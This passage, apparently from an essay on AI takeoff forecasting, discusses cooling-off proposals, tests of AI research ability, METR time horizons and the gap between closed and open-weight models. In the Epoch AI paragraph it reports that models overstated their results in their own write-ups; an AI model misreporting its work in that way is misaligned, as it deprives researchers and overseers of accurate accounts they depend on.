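These limits affect the generation time, which Ord wanted laboratories to report. Release dates are a poor substitute. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but two releases can share the same initial training, so they may not be separate generations.

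Governments could also set a minimum time between rounds of improvement. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a newly trained breakthrough model to work on the next one. By Ord's reasoning, this rule would prevent singular growth if everyone followed it, although each round could still bring a large improvement.

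### How good is AI at research?

Tests of AI's research ability seem to give contradictory results. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts.

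That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was smooth, the best models began about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts and matched them around the middle of 2026. AI would then have overtaken the experts on these tasks without a jump, as Christiano expected.

The same month, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with a much less impressive result. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither model had seen the human method, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

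Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. A model does well on TasteVal if it learns a lot from each experiment on a problem someone else has chosen. On Epoch AI's test, a model has to come up with a new idea that works, and making good use of experiments doesn't help much if they all explore the wrong idea.

The tests also differed in the human work they compared the models with. TasteVal used attempts that experts made for the study, while Epoch AI's test used a successful method picked from the work of a whole research field. Many people probably tried other methods that failed, and the models weren't compared with those failures. A model could therefore be better than a typical expert and still fall far short of the best idea from thousands of experts. The tests also used different models, though this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in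 results.

Agents have shown similar weaknesses in real research projects. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported that agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks are a poor guide here because they mostly contain narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

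METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Efficient experiments help self-improvement even without brilliant ideas. If computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, an AI that learns as much from half the computing power has the same effect as doubling the laboratory's research computers. But if a lack of new methods limits progress, Epoch AI's result matters more. Laboratories probably depend on both, and the balance may change as AI takes over the easier work.

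### METR's time horizons

METR is best known for a chart of "time horizons". Its staff measure how long people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and then test AI models on the same tasks. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person about five hours, its 50% time horizon is about five hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

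*METR Time Horizons* reports that these horizons tripled every year before 2024 but were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, or doubling every 3.6 months. It attributes the faster growth to training by trial and error, and predicts that growth will slow once this training uses a large share of developers' computing budgets. METR's update of November 2026 adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A constant doubling time would mean no jump in the past year.

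The latest horizons, however, are very uncertain. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with five hours for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the five-hour figure is exact, the doubling time between the two models could have been anything from three weeks to two and a half years.

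The interval is so wide because the best models can already do nearly all the tasks in the older test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that these abilities have become harder to measure. Longer tasks help, but few people have time to complete them for comparison, so METR more often has to estimate how long a person would take.

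Equal increases in the time horizon also don't always represent equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. A slight improvement in a model could therefore raise its horizon from 2 minutes to 30, almost four doublings, and look like a sudden leap. Outside this range, difficulty rises much more steadily with the logarithm of human time. The newest models' horizons are well above this range, so this problem doesn't explain their recent gains.

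Mistakes in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts and other sources of uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If all the horizons are off by the same factor, the trend stays the same. The trend would change if the errors were larger for longer tasks, for instance because METR recruited better people for them. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

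A larger problem is that time horizons may be a bad guide to work inside a laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold difference would amount to about 20 months of progress.

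Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Real tasks often have unclear goals and depend on knowledge nobody has written down, so it makes sense that AI does worse on them. His comparison is a strong reason not to treat a time horizon of several days as evidence that AI can replace a researcher for several days. It doesn't show that research isn't accelerating, because AI can still help a lot by doing many short tasks.

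### Is one developer pulling away?

A single-project takeoff would require one developer's lead to keep growing. One measure of a lead is how long ago the best closed models, which only their developers can copy, were as good as the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that this gap was about three months. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

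In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. They may be weaker in this field than in general, or their developers may have concentrated on the popular benchmarks that Raschka used. Either way, Hanson's expectation that gains would spread has held up well so far. If a project started a takeoff with public models this close behind, it would need to accelerate very quickly to get far ahead before others caught up.

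A lead of constant length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, as in Davidson's examples. Developers of open-weight models could therefore stay three months behind while the gap in ability widens.

METR estimates that progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 at Anthropic and 1.4 across all developers. If Anthropic really were improving at 1.9 times the old pace and everyone else at 1.4 times, its lead would grow by about three months every year. But METR also offers other possible explanations for the difference, such as Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, and these would mean that its lead was not growing in this way.

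The estimates for open-weight models also leave out models that companies keep private. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell and guesses that they use AI with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. A company could therefore gain more from AI than its rivals even if everyone had the same model.

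Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead the unreleased models are. In METR's data on Anthropic, dprkay noticed two internal models with the same dates as public ones. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Other models may stay private for longer. If the leading company's best private model were two months ahead of its best public one, and the developer of the best open-weight model released everything immediately, the true gap between the two developers would be five months instead of three. The gap would be less than five months if the open-weight developer also had a better unreleased model.
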